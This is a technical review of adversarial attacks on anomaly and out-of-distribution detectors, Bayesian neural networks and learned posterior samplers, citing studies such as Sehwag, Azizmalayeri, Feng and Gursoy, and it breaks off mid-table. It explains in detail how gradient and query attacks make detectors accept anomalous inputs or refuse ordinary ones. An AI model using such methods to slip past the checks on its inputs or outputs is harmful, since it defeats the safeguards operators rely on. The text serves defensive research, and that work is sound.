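Tiny changes are enough because an image contains so many numbers. Suppose a small colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the detector's score changes at a rate of 0.05 per unit of change in each. If each number can change by at most 8/255, altering one moves the score by at most 0.0016, while altering all of them in the right directions moves it by 4.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.09, about 55 times less. A detector that tolerates random noise may therefore fail against a deliberately chosen change of the same size.

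### Confidence, energy and feature distance

PGD works on very different scores because it needs only a gradient. One such score is the softmax response, the probability of the most likely class. Suppose an animal classifier sees a photograph of a house number and computes raw class scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 1 for frog. The softmax gives cat a probability of 0.58, so a system that requires 0.9 refuses the image. If the attacker's changes raise the score for cat to 8, the probability becomes 0.998 and the system accepts. The attacker could raise the score for any class instead, just as evading a misfit trigger requires a good fit with only one hypothesis, whichever it is.

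Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, attack confidence scores by altering anomalous images to lower the entropy of the class probabilities, which concentrates the probability on one class. They alter ordinary images to spread the probabilities more evenly.

An energy score uses the raw class scores z₁, z₂ and so on before the softmax normalises them:

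energy = −log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

An energy-based detector treats inputs with low energy as normal. In the example, raising the score for cat from 2 to 8 lowers the energy from −2.55 to −8.00. Raising all three scores by 6 would lower it to −8.55 and leave the softmax probabilities unchanged. An attacker can therefore get past an energy-based detector by raising every score, but raising one class score defeats both energy-based and softmax-based detectors.

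Other detectors use features, the numbers a network computes from the image before its class scores. The Mahalanobis detector fits a normal distribution to the features of each class, usually with the same covariance for every class. It scores an input by its distance from the nearest class centre, measured in units of the features' spread. This score is the closest of the three to a misfit trigger. If each class is a hypothesis about the features, its tail probability falls as the distance grows, so the nearest class has the largest tail probability. A limit on the distance then amounts to a threshold α on that probability.

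The detector is vulnerable at the step from image to features. In the sensor example, an attacker had to change the reading by 3 to bring it three standard deviations closer to a hypothesis. A network can amplify changes, so altering each pixel by 3 per cent may move the features by much more, and an attacker can use the gradient to find which alterations do this. Chen and colleagues attack a version of the detector that combines distances from several network layers into one score, and they follow the gradient of that score.

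### The first attacks on OOD detectors

*Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) applied PGD to OOD images to fool OOD detectors. Earlier research on adversarial examples had started from ordinary images, and earlier research on OOD detection had assumed that nobody was trying to fool the detector. One of the paper's targets was ODIN, a detector that uses a classifier's confidence after two adjustments. ODIN first nudges each input in the direction that raises confidence, because this tends to raise confidence more for ordinary inputs than for OOD ones. It then divides the class scores by a large constant.

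They ran ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10 and set its threshold to accept 95 per cent of ordinary images. ODIN detected more than 78 per cent of unaltered images from each foreign source they tried. They then used 100 steps of PGD to push each foreign image towards a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 class. ODIN missed 68.8 per cent of the altered ImageNet photographs at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 97.4 per cent at 16/255. It missed 99.8 per cent of the altered handwritten digits at the larger budget.

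The attack optimised only for high confidence in the chosen class and had no term for ODIN. Fooling the classifier was enough to fool the detector, because ODIN treats high confidence as a sign of an ordinary input. For images of pure random noise, the detector's resistance depended on the network. ODIN missed only 4.2 per cent of them at 16/255 on one network, but close to 100 per cent on another.

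A second detector did better. It used a classifier trained to spread its probability evenly over the classes on synthetic OOD images. It caught 83.5 per cent of the ImageNet images before the attack and missed 47.5 per cent when the perturbation was limited to 16/255, the highest miss rate for any image source. Even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit, the miss rate did not approach 100 per cent, and they suspected this was because the network's gradients were uninformative.

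An attacker who can change an image without limit can turn it into any other, including an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph, and the detector accepts 95 per cent of those. Acceptable images were therefore within reach of nearly every starting point, but the search failed to find them. When a gradient attack fails, the cause may be a flaw in the attack, so the failure may not be evidence that the detector is strong.

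Chen and colleagues fooled detectors using ten-step attacks with a budget of 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. One target was Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated images. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised its false positive rate, the share of OOD images misclassified as ordinary, by 95.52 percentage points. The tests attacked both ordinary and OOD images, so the increase may reflect both.

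These detectors mostly relied on a classifier's confidence, which does not measure fit. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) instead attacked four methods designed to give higher uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs. One was an ensemble of networks, one measured the distance to class centres, and two used Gaussian processes, statistical models whose uncertainty usually grows with distance from the training data.

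At each step, the attack by Zeng and colleagues finds the class the model currently rates most likely and increases the model's confidence in it. This usually takes a shorter path than pushing the image towards a class chosen in advance. They tested the attack with images of letters on models trained on handwritten digits, and with images of house numbers on models trained on CIFAR-10. They report that it made all four kinds of model confident about images they would otherwise have refused. Gaussian processes and class centres are closer to a test of fit than plain confidence is, but here they too relied on features computed by a network, which the attacker could change.

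### Retesting detectors that claimed to be robust

By 2022, several groups had proposed detectors designed to withstand such attacks. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues argued in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) that evaluations of these detectors had used tiny perturbation budgets or attacked the wrong part of the system. They retested the detectors with PGD aimed directly at the detection score, using a perturbation budget of 8/255.

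They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher misfit score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The results below are for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight sources of OOD images.

| Detector | No attack | Only OOD images attacked | Both kinds attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, softmax response | 0.975 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
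| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| OSAD, softmax response | 0.698 | 0.407 | 0.154 |
| ALOE, softmax response | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The vision transformer is a standard network with no special protection. OSAD is an earlier defence, as is ALOE, which Chen and colleagues proposed. ATD is Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own defence, trained against attacks on both ordinary and OOD images.

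Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that almost all earlier defences did worse than chance, which is true when the attacker alters both kinds of image and so in effect doubles the budget. The middle column shows the results for evasion alone, which are slightly better. ALOE stayed just above chance, and the best of the older defences reached about 0.65. The failure of the Mahalanobis score matters most for misfit triggers because the score closely resembles one. It was nearly perfect without an attack, but evasion alone reduced it to chance.

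An AUROC of 0.172 means that a disguised OOD image usually looks more normal to the detector than a genuine CIFAR-10 image. A two-sided test, like the one that caught forged meter readings for fitting too well, might catch images that look unusually normal, but an attacker can avoid producing them by stopping as soon as the score drops below the threshold.

The retest also showed that attacking OSAD's classifier was not a fair test of its detector, or the reverse, because each attack did most damage to the part it targeted. The original evaluation of OSAD used perturbations aimed at the classifier, in the hope that these would also disrupt the detector. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered ordinary images in this way, OSAD's AUROC was 0.813 and its classification accuracy was 42 per cent. When they targeted the detection score instead, its AUROC was 0.544 and its accuracy was 78 per cent.

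### Attackers who can only send queries

All the attacks so far assume that the attacker has the network. An attacker who can only submit inputs can't compute a gradient, but can estimate one if the system returns a numerical score. The attacker slightly changes one part of the image, sees how the score changes, and repeats this for the other parts. Testing the image's 3,072 numbers one at a time would take more than 3,000 queries for a single step, so practical methods change random groups of numbers together.

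Sehwag and colleagues used such a method against Clarifai's image moderation service, which returned confidence scores for "safe" and four kinds of objectionable content. They started with 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and random noise. The attack made the service classify every image as each of the four objectionable kinds, with a mean confidence of 0.7, after an average of about 3,000 queries. The target was a classifier rather than an OOD detector, but many detectors compare confidence with a threshold.

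If the system reveals only whether it accepts or refuses an input, the attacker has no score from which to estimate a gradient. The attacker can still blend an ordinary image that the system accepts with the anomalous one, and use binary search to find the blend at which the system begins to refuse. Ten queries locate this point to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images. From there, the attacker can try small moves towards the anomalous image and keep those that the system accepts. This takes many more queries than an attack with scores, and an operator who keeps records may notice a long series of almost identical images.

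An attacker can also compute perturbations on a substitute network and hope they transfer to the real detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested this against ATD, using perturbations computed on seven other detectors. Disguising OOD images this way lowered ATD's AUROC from 0.943 to between 0.914 and 0.940, while attacking ATD directly lowered it to 0.862. Transfer was weak here, but ATD's training against attacks may partly explain this, and the substitutes were different networks.

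### An attacker who knows the detector

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) still describes the leading OOD detectors as highly susceptible to attack. It also reports that detectors which alter each input before scoring it tend to resist attacks in only one direction. ODIN alters an input to make it look more normal, whereas a newer detector called PRO searches for the small change that makes it look least normal. PRO would probably detect an anomalous input disguised as normal if a small change can undo the disguise, while ODIN's alteration would probably help the attacker.

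*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on attackers who know their target. The TriScore detector attaches to an existing classifier and combines three signals: an energy score, an estimate of how small a change in the features would overturn the classifier's decision, and a measure of how much the class probabilities shift when the detector flips or slightly crops the image. The idea is that a perturbation that preserves one of these signals will probably disturb another.

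In the main experiments, ten attacks altered ordinary ImageNet photographs to make the classifier err, without taking TriScore into account. Averaged over these attacks, TriScore's AUROC was 0.62 to 0.72 across the four networks tested, higher than that of 15 other detectors on every network. But at a threshold that flags 5 per cent of clean images, TriScore flagged only 6.4 to 13.2 per cent of the attacked ones, depending on the network.

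Gursoy and Mansard then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. The attacker tries to make the classifier err while keeping the TriScore low, and computes a gradient for each aim. The attack scales both gradients to the same length, multiplies the one that lowers the TriScore by a weight λ, and adds them. At λ = 0 the attacker ignores the detector, and at λ = 1 both aims count equally.

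JOINT@5, the measure of success, is the percentage of images that the classifier gets wrong and the detector fails to flag, at a threshold that flags 5 per cent of clean images. Each attack ran for 40 steps on 2,000 images with a budget of 4/255. The last column below is derived from the number of images each network classified correctly before the attack.

| Network | λ = 0 | Best λ for the attacker | λ = 4 | Wrong before any attack |
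|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 24.2 | 24.4 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 86.5 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 99.3 | 21.6 | 19.0 |

With the best λ, the weight on the detector, which was 0.25 or 0.5, the attacker succeeded on about 86 to 99 per cent of the images. With λ = 4, the attack favoured a low TriScore so heavily that it hardly fooled the classifier, and the success rate was close to the share of images that the network already got wrong. Testing only a large λ would have made TriScore look strong, so the study tried several values.

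The λ = 0 column shows how a non-adaptive test misleads. Of the four networks, TriScore does worst on Swin-T against an attacker who knows the detector, yet at λ = 0 it appears to do best there, with fewer undetected errors under attack (16.3 per cent) than the total errors the network makes without any attack (19.0 per cent). An attack on the classifier alone also disturbs TriScore's signals, which let the detector catch most of the attacked images on Swin-T. An attacker can avoid this disturbance and still fool the classifier, which got at least 99.7 per cent of its previously correct images wrong with the best λ.

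One of TriScore's signals is hard to differentiate because its formula already contains a gradient. The attacker treated that gradient as a constant when computing each step, and this rough approximation was enough. The attack also ran only once per image, without restarts from other points, so a more persistent attacker might do even better. Gursoy and Mansard accept that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who knows about it, and they limit their claims to attackers who don't.

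The same altered images also got past five detectors that the attacker had not targeted, including the softmax response and the plain energy score, at least 99 per cent of the time. All five use the same network as TriScore, which probably explains why the attack transferred so much better here than in the tests on ATD. An operator who uses a publicly available network may therefore gain little by keeping the choice of detector secret.

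These results don't measure how often an attacker could disguise an anomalous input. The TriScore attack starts with an ordinary photograph, which the detector would usually accept, and must change the classifier's answer without the detector flagging the image. An attacker disguising an OOD image starts above the detector's threshold and only has to get below it, whatever the classifier's answer. This attacker has one aim instead of two but starts further from acceptance, so success at one task doesn't show how hard the other is. The work of Sehwag, Zeng and Azizmalayeri and their colleagues is still the better evidence on attacks that start from OOD images.

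### How much depends on the small budget?

Few attackers outside a laboratory have to keep every colour value within 8/255 of the original, which may reduce the practical relevance of these experiments. Sehwag and colleagues argue for keeping the limit because it preserves whatever content the attacker wants to keep and lets researchers measure how close successful attacks lie to arbitrary starting points. Evasion also requires some limit, because an attacker who replaces an anomaly with an ordinary photograph has removed the anomaly rather than disguised it.

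The exact percentages depend on the budget. ODIN's miss rate on ImageNet images rose from 68.8 to 97.4 per cent when the budget doubled. Claims of robustness depend on it even more. Chen and colleagues evaluated ALOE at 1/255 and found large improvements over earlier detectors, but when it was retested at 8/255, it was barely better than chance at spotting disguised images. An attacker with a larger budget can still use any attack that succeeds at 1/255, so a test at that budget can show that a detector is vulnerable, but it gives no evidence that the detector is safe at 8/255. A change of budget doesn't explain the effect of knowing the detector, because Gursoy and Mansard used 4/255 for every value of λ.

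The standard budget is also unrealistic because it lets the attacker set every pixel exactly, which makes the task too easy. Someone who tampers with an object in front of a camera cannot control the lighting, angle or distance. Sehwag and colleagues accounted for this by optimising their images over random variations in lighting, angle and size. They printed custom signs, with no limit on how far the design could depart from the original inside the sign's outline, and a recognition system classified them as the intended traffic sign 95.2 per cent of the time. This attack also targeted a classifier, so the result doesn't show how often such a sign would get past an OOD detector.

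An attack's success can depend as much on the input it starts from as on how much it changes that input. Sehwag and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist perturbations of up to 8/255. Within that limit, attacks reached the chosen class 22.9 per cent of the time when they started from CIFAR-10 images and 87.9 per cent of the time when they started from random noise. An attacker who only needs some anomalous input to get through, whatever its content, can try many starting points and keep the one that works.

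## Does averaging over many hypotheses make the trigger harder to fool?

Most detectors attacked so far rely on one trained network, so an attacker has to fool only that network. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many hypotheses, each a set of weights, so an attacker would seem to need a single change that fools nearly all of them.

### The argument from disagreement

The hope that this protects a system rests on a short argument:

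1. All hypotheses with a substantial posterior probability fit the training data, so they make similar predictions for inputs that resemble the data.
2. Far from the data, nothing forces them to agree, so their predictions differ.
3. An attacked input lies away from the data, because the changes that fool a network rarely look like the variation among real inputs.
4. The hypotheses therefore disagree about an attacked input, and a system that abstains when they disagree will refuse it.

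To measure disagreement, researchers split the entropy of the averaged prediction into two parts:

total uncertainty = average entropy of the individual predictions + mutual information

The mutual information is the part of the total entropy that comes from disagreement between hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and another gives "dog" 0.99. Their average is even odds, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.92 bits. If both hypotheses had given even odds, the total entropy would also be 1 bit, but the mutual information would be zero.

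Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, trained four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and changes every pixel by the full budget in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The networks misclassified many of the altered digits, but the mutual information and two other measures of uncertainty rose with the strength of the attack, much as they did when the researchers added random noise. Rawat and colleagues concluded that uncertainty could be used to detect attacks. However, their attack aimed only at a wrong label, without trying to keep the uncertainty low. One of their networks was also highly confident about some images of meaningless noise, so hypotheses can agree even on inputs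 far from the training data.

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) studies why mutual information seems to work, with tests on photographs of cats and dogs. It also reports failures in Monte Carlo dropout, which approximates the posterior with little compute by switching off random parts of a network at each prediction. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018), by the same researchers, maps MNIST images onto a plane and compares dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method usually considered the gold standard. Dropout's uncertainty was low in some places where HMC's was not. An attacker could find these "holes" by querying the model at each point of a grid on the plane, without gradients, and so produce garbage images that the model classified with high confidence. An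 ensemble of dropout models covered some of the holes. How reliably hypotheses disagree away from the data therefore depends on how well the system samples them.

### Gradients that cancel out

A different argument is that averaging hides the direction in which the attacker should move. Carbone and colleagues conjectured this in 2020, and Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues proved it under certain conditions in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022).

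Suppose a model's two inputs are always equal in the training data, so all the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂. The data determine how the prediction changes along the line but not across it. One hypothesis might predict an increase of 5 for each unit moved off the line, while another fits the data equally well and predicts a decrease of 5. The average of the two doesn't change with movement off the line, so its gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow there. Real images may be similar, because they occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values.

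Under the theorem, this cancellation is exact for an infinitely wide network if the data lie in a flat subspace and the system averages over the true posterior. With unlimited data, the network also makes no errors on the data, so the gradient of its error along the data vanishes. Real networks are finite and use an approximate posterior. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that a tiny but nonzero gradient can still guide an attack, because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign.

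They also note that only the average gradient vanishes, while its variance generally does not, which limits how much the theorem helps a system that abstains. In the example, the two hypotheses' predictions differ by 10 at a distance of 1 from the line and by 5 at a distance of 0.5. An attacker who wants the hypotheses to agree about an anomalous input can therefore move it towards the line by following the decrease in this difference. So even where the theorem holds, it protects the averaged prediction but not the disagreement that serves as the warning signal.

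The group's experiments appeared to support the theory. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1 on pixel values from 0 to 1, PGD failed on 86 per cent of images against a network using HMC, compared with 33 per cent against an ordinary network.

### Errors in the early experiments

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the published code behind several claims of this kind and found coding errors that made the attacks too weak or the detectors look better than they were.

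All the code they examined contained the same error. Standard attack software expects raw class scores and applies the softmax to them, but a Bayesian network already outputs probabilities. Applying the softmax again turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.73 and 0.27. The attack is weaker because it relies on these distorted values.

Smith and Gal's code had further problems. It added noise to images whose pixel values ran from 0 to 255 and then capped every value at 1, which left the noisy images almost identical. The network was very certain about these ruined images, and the test counted accepting them as a success, so the detector looked better than it was. The code also left part of the network in training mode, so the detector might have distinguished groups of images by their batch statistics. After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, refusing the most uncertain images no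 longer improved accuracy on the rest.

In the code of Carbone, Bortolussi and their colleagues, the attack averaged the gradients from each sampled network. It should have used the gradient of the averaged prediction's error, because the system acts on the averaged prediction. Very large class scores also caused numerical overflow, which set many gradients to zero. An attack that follows a zero gradient leaves the image unchanged, so the network appears robust. For a network using HMC on MNIST, the corrections lowered accuracy under PGD from the reported 97 per cent to 2.2 per cent.

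Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorem. They argue that the experiments do not show its effect in real networks.

### Attacking the label and then the uncertainty

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with four methods of approximating the posterior: HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, and two kinds of variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. The parameter-space version approximates the distribution of the weights, and the function-space version approximates the distribution of the functions that the weights produce. The attacker knew the whole model and could draw samples from its posterior.

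Their strongest attack, PGD+, has two stages:

1. Take 40 steps that push the averaged prediction away from its original label.
2. From there, take 40 more steps that lower the total uncertainty, staying within the budget around the original image.

PGD+ uses the network's own prediction in place of the correct label. The test used sets in which half the images were attacked, and the system refused the images it was most uncertain about. The results are given as average selective accuracy, which is the accuracy on the accepted images, averaged over refusal rates from 0 to 99 per cent in steps of one percentage point. Refusing images at random gives about 50 per cent.

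On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, PGD+ reduced the score to 60 per cent for HMC and to between 18 and 27 per cent for the other methods. Even the 40-step attack that targeted only the label left most of the networks with scores far below 50 per cent. After the one-step FGSM, however, the networks were still more uncertain about attacked images than about ordinary ones. This explains how Rawat and colleagues saw uncertainty rise but drew too hopeful a conclusion from it.

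In an earlier study, *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) attacked a Gaussian process classifier, whose uncertainty changes smoothly and is easier to optimise. They searched for the smallest change to an input that would produce a wrong answer with more than 95 per cent confidence and no more uncertainty than the original input. Every search produced a wrong answer, though the confidence often fell just short of the target. Bayesian neural networks also misclassified many of these inputs with high confidence and low uncertainty, even though the attack had not used them. The tasks were small, with two classes and 750 training examples.

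Since then, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) has tested Bayesian networks trained to resist attack. Its tests include PGD+ and an attack that raises entropy.

### Disguising images from another source

Feng and colleagues' experiment that comes closest to testing evasion of a misfit trigger starts from out-of-distribution (OOD) images. The MNIST version mixed equal numbers of digits and FashionMNIST clothing images. A digit classifier is always wrong about clothing, so a good detector should refuse the clothing first. The researchers altered only the clothing images, and only to lower the uncertainty. The table shows average selective accuracy in per cent.

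| Method | Unaltered | Random noise added | One-step attack | 40-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 83.9 | 83.7 | 61.0 | 47.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.9 | 83.8 | 55.2 | 20.0 |
| Parameter-space variational inference | 83.9 | 83.8 | 48.2 | 18.0 |
| Function-space variational inference | 84.1 | 84.2 | 60.0 | 15.5 |

Feng and colleagues give the lowest and highest possible scores as 12.5 and 87.5 per cent, assuming that accuracy changes linearly as the system refuses more images. Accuracy actually follows a curve, because the number of accepted images shrinks. If the system refuses a quarter of all the images and every refused image is a digit, a third of the remaining images are digits, not a quarter. The corrected limits are about 15 and 85 per cent, so all four methods were nearly perfect before the attack. Afterwards, function-space variational inference,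 which Feng and colleagues describe as the state of the art among approximate methods, ranked almost every disguised picture of clothing as more certain than the digits.

HMC resisted best, as expected if a better approximation to the posterior has fewer weaknesses to exploit. Even so, it did slightly worse than refusing images at random. Feng and colleagues could run it only on a network with about 100,000 weights, because larger ones need too much computation. It is not known whether an accurate posterior over a large network would resist better. On CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the OOD images, an attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced all three of the approximations that do scale to about 15 per cent.

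### Refusing a fixed share of inputs

Feng and colleagues describe the result as fooling the network into rejecting ordinary images, although they never altered an ordinary image. Average selective accuracy fixes the share of images that the system refuses, so if the anomalies look certain, the system has to refuse ordinary images instead.

Under a fixed threshold, disguising the anomalies does not affect whether the system refuses the other inputs. Suppose a system receives 900 ordinary inputs and 100 anomalous ones, and that without an attack every anomaly scores above every ordinary input. One version of the system refuses the 100 highest-scoring inputs. Another refuses every input that scores above a fixed threshold between the two groups. In the evasion attack, the attacker lowers every anomaly's score below those of the ordinary inputs. In the forced-abstention attack, the attacker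 raises the scores of 300 ordinary inputs above those of the anomalies.

| Rule | Refused without an attack | Refused under evasion | Refused under forced abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 100 scores | 100 anomalous | 100 ordinary | 100 ordinary |
| Fixed threshold | 100 anomalous | none | 300 ordinary, 100 anomalous |

With a fixed share, either attack causes both kinds of harm. Evasion pushes ordinary inputs into the refused group, and forced abstention pushes anomalies out of it. But refusals never exceed 100, which matters if a small team has to review them. A fixed threshold keeps catching the anomalies during a forced-abstention attack, but the team then has 400 cases to review.

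An operator may be refusing a fixed share of inputs without having chosen to. If the operator regularly adjusts the threshold so that the system refuses 10 per cent of recent inputs, a successful evasion attack lowers the refusal rate. The operator then tightens the threshold, and the system starts to refuse ordinary inputs.

### Steering the whole prediction

The second stage of PGD+ lowers a single measure of uncertainty. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) presents an attack that targets the whole predictive distribution. The attacker chooses a target distribution, such as one with twice the original mean and four times the variance. The attack then searches within the budget for an altered input x′ whose predictive distribution is as close as possible to the target, measured by relative entropy.

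The attacker doesn't need a formula for the posterior. It is enough to draw hypotheses from it and to calculate, for each hypothesis h, the probability of an outcome and how that probability changes with the input. At each step the attacker draws an outcome y from the target distribution and moves the input in the direction that makes y more probable:

direction = average of ∇p(y | x′, h) / average of p(y | x′, h)

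Both averages run over the posterior, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input. Estimating these averages from small samples gives a biased answer. Suppose half the hypotheses give y a probability of 0.1 and half give it 0.3. The true average is 0.2, and dividing by it multiplies the gradient by 5. An attacker who samples one hypothesis at a time multiplies by 10 half the time and by 3.3 otherwise, which averages 6.7. Arce and colleagues remove this bias by occasionally drawing much larger samples and using them to correct the small-sample estimate.

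In one test, a small Bayesian network predicted the quality of a wine from 11 chemical measurements. The attacker wanted to double the predicted mean and quadruple the variance. After the attack, the predicted probability that the quality exceeded 7.5 rose from almost zero to more than 90 per cent. A person who saw only the wider spread of the new prediction might mistake it for justified uncertainty about an excellent wine.

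### Raising and lowering uncertainty

Arce and colleagues also attacked a digit classifier with two layers of ten neurons that used variational inference. One attack raised the entropy of its predictions for MNIST digits, and the other lowered it for notMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J. With a budget of 0.5, the attack on the digits made the network nearly useless for telling the two sets apart. Lowering the entropy for the letters was harder, but at the same budget it also removed most of the difference between the sets.

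They measured the budget as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 0.018 in each of an image's 784 pixels. Feng and colleagues allowed 0.3 in each. The attack was therefore far smaller, but the network was also far smaller.

One likely reason the two directions differ is that low entropy requires the hypotheses to agree. If nine of ten hypotheses assign probability 1 to an image showing an A and the tenth assigns probability 1 to something else, the averaged prediction still has an entropy of 0.47 bits. An attacker who wants low entropy therefore has to make nearly every hypothesis predict the same answer. High entropy can come from hypotheses predicting different answers or from each one spreading its probability over several answers.

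Raising uncertainty was not always easy, however. Arce and colleagues tried to quadruple the predictive variance of a linear regression with two inputs and only ten observations, without moving the mean. The variance combines the noise in the outcome, which the attacker cannot change, and the disagreement among the hypotheses, which grows with distance from the data. The attack correctly moved most inputs away from the data, but even moves that were large compared with the spread of the data fell short of the target. The inputs had a standard deviation of 1 and the noise a variance of 1. By a rough calculation, with ten observations, the disagreement adds about one eleventh of the squared distance from the centre to the variance. An input near the centre would have to end up almost 6 standard deviations away to reach four times the original variance, whereas a budget of 2 raises the variance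 only to about 1.6.

With 1,000 observations, the hypotheses agree so closely that raising the variance is practically impossible. An exception was when the two inputs were almost perfectly correlated. The data then contained little information about what happens when one input changes without the other, so an attack could increase the variance, though it also moved the mean. Image pixels are also strongly correlated, which may partly explain why the digit classifier was so much easier to disturb.

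### Attackers with partial knowledge

Arce and colleagues repeated the wine attack with less information. The attacker tried to raise the wine's estimated market value from about 1.4 to 3. An attacker who had the training data but not the network's architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker who used only the seven most informative measurements missed the target by 0.43 on average, and one who had a third of the training data missed it by 0.73. An attacker who used only the seven least informative measurements missed by 1.36, so the attack achieved little.

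Attacks on the whole predictive distribution also kept most of their strength, except when the attacker had only the least informative measurements. But in the synthetic regression, an attacker with different data and a different prior never raised the uncertainty, whatever the budget. Arce and colleagues take this as a sign that secrecy can help, though they consider it only a partial solution. The regression is much simpler than the networks that Grosse and colleagues fooled with attacks built on another model.

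### From disagreement to fit

All these attacks target predictive uncertainty rather than a test of whether every hypothesis fits badly. A Bayesian classifier does not directly allow such a test, because its hypotheses give only the probability of a label for a given image. They do not give the probability of the image itself, so there is no tail probability to compare with α. A misfit trigger for images needs hypotheses that describe how images arise, and none of these studies attacked a Bayesian system with such hypotheses.

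The fit trigger takes the largest tail probability across the hypotheses, so every additional hypothesis gives an attacker another one that an anomalous reading can be made to fit. In the sensor example, an attacker had to lower the anomalous reading of 20 by 2.71 before hypothesis C, with its mean of 14, explained it well enough. Adding a hypothesis with a mean of 16 reduces this to 0.71. It also makes forced abstention harder, because an attacker then has to move an ordinary reading of 15 by 4.29 instead of 2.29.

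Replacing the maximum with an average would help only a little. With ten equally weighted hypotheses, a single tail probability of 0.01 keeps the average at the 0.001 threshold even if the other nine are zero. One hypothesis is still enough for acceptance, although it has to fit within 2.58 standard deviations instead of 3.29.

The asymmetry that Arce and colleagues found may therefore reverse for a misfit trigger, making evasion easier than forced abstention. Forced abstention also becomes easier if the sampler has missed the hypotheses that would fit an ordinary input.

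## What goes wrong when a learned sampler supplies the hypotheses?

A misfit trigger can test only the hypotheses it receives. The sensor example has three, so a system can test them all. But a model of an epidemic or a nerve cell has endless settings, and a system that must respond quickly can't run a new search through them for every observation. One solution is to train a network to propose hypotheses. This gives an attacker a second target, because the network may propose bad hypotheses even when the model contains a good one.

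### How a network learns to propose hypotheses

The standard slow method, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), wanders among the hypotheses and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is one version of it. MCMC has to start again for each new observation, whereas amortized inference does most of the work in advance:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random from the prior.
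2. Simulate an observation from it and store the pair. Repeat this many times, perhaps 100,000.
3. Train a network that takes an observation and returns a distribution over hypotheses, so that it gives a high probability to the hypothesis behind each simulated observation.
4. When a real observation arrives, pass it through the network and draw K hypotheses from the resulting distribution.
5. Apply the misfit trigger to the observation and these K hypotheses.

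The first four steps are called neural posterior estimation. Training minimises the average of −log q(h | x) over the simulated pairs, where q(h | x) is the probability the network assigns to hypothesis h given observation x. With unlimited simulations and a flexible enough network, the average is lowest when q equals the true posterior. But with limited training, errors on a small set of unusual observations barely affect the average, and an attacker can search for those observations.

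Generative flow networks are another kind of learned sampler. They build a hypothesis piece by piece, for example by adding one causal link at a time to a diagram, and learn to produce each finished hypothesis with probability proportional to a given score. If the score is the prior times the likelihood, the samples follow the posterior.

### A bad sample from a good model

Suppose the sensor from the earlier example reads 14, which hypothesis C predicts exactly, and an attacker raises the reading to 14.1. The true posterior still gives C a probability of 0.90, but a flaw in the network at this reading makes it propose hypothesis A, whose mean is 10, on every draw. The reading is 4.1 standard deviations from A's mean, so its tail probability is 0.00004 and its misfit score is 4.4. The trigger fires, although the score under C would be only 0.04. If the system had tested all three hypotheses,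 the attacker would have needed to move the reading by 3.29 instead of 0.1.

The misfit is spurious because it comes from the sample, not the model. Such errors can only raise the score, because the largest tail probability among the K proposed hypotheses can't exceed the largest among all hypotheses. A misled sampler therefore never makes an anomaly look better explained than a full search would. As long as step 5 uses the real model and the complete data, attacks on the sampler alone can force abstention but can't enable evasion.

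### Small changes that mislead the sampler

In *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023) attacked neural posterior estimation on six benchmark tasks. They used 200 steps of projected gradient descent to find the change to an observation that most altered the network's posterior, measured by relative entropy. They capped the Euclidean norm of the change at values from 0.1 to 2 times the average spread of the simulated data.

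The table gives the largest budget for each task. The last column gives the typical size of the measurement noise on the same scale, calculated from the noise level and the number of measurements.

| Task | Observation | Unknowns | Largest budget | Typical noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
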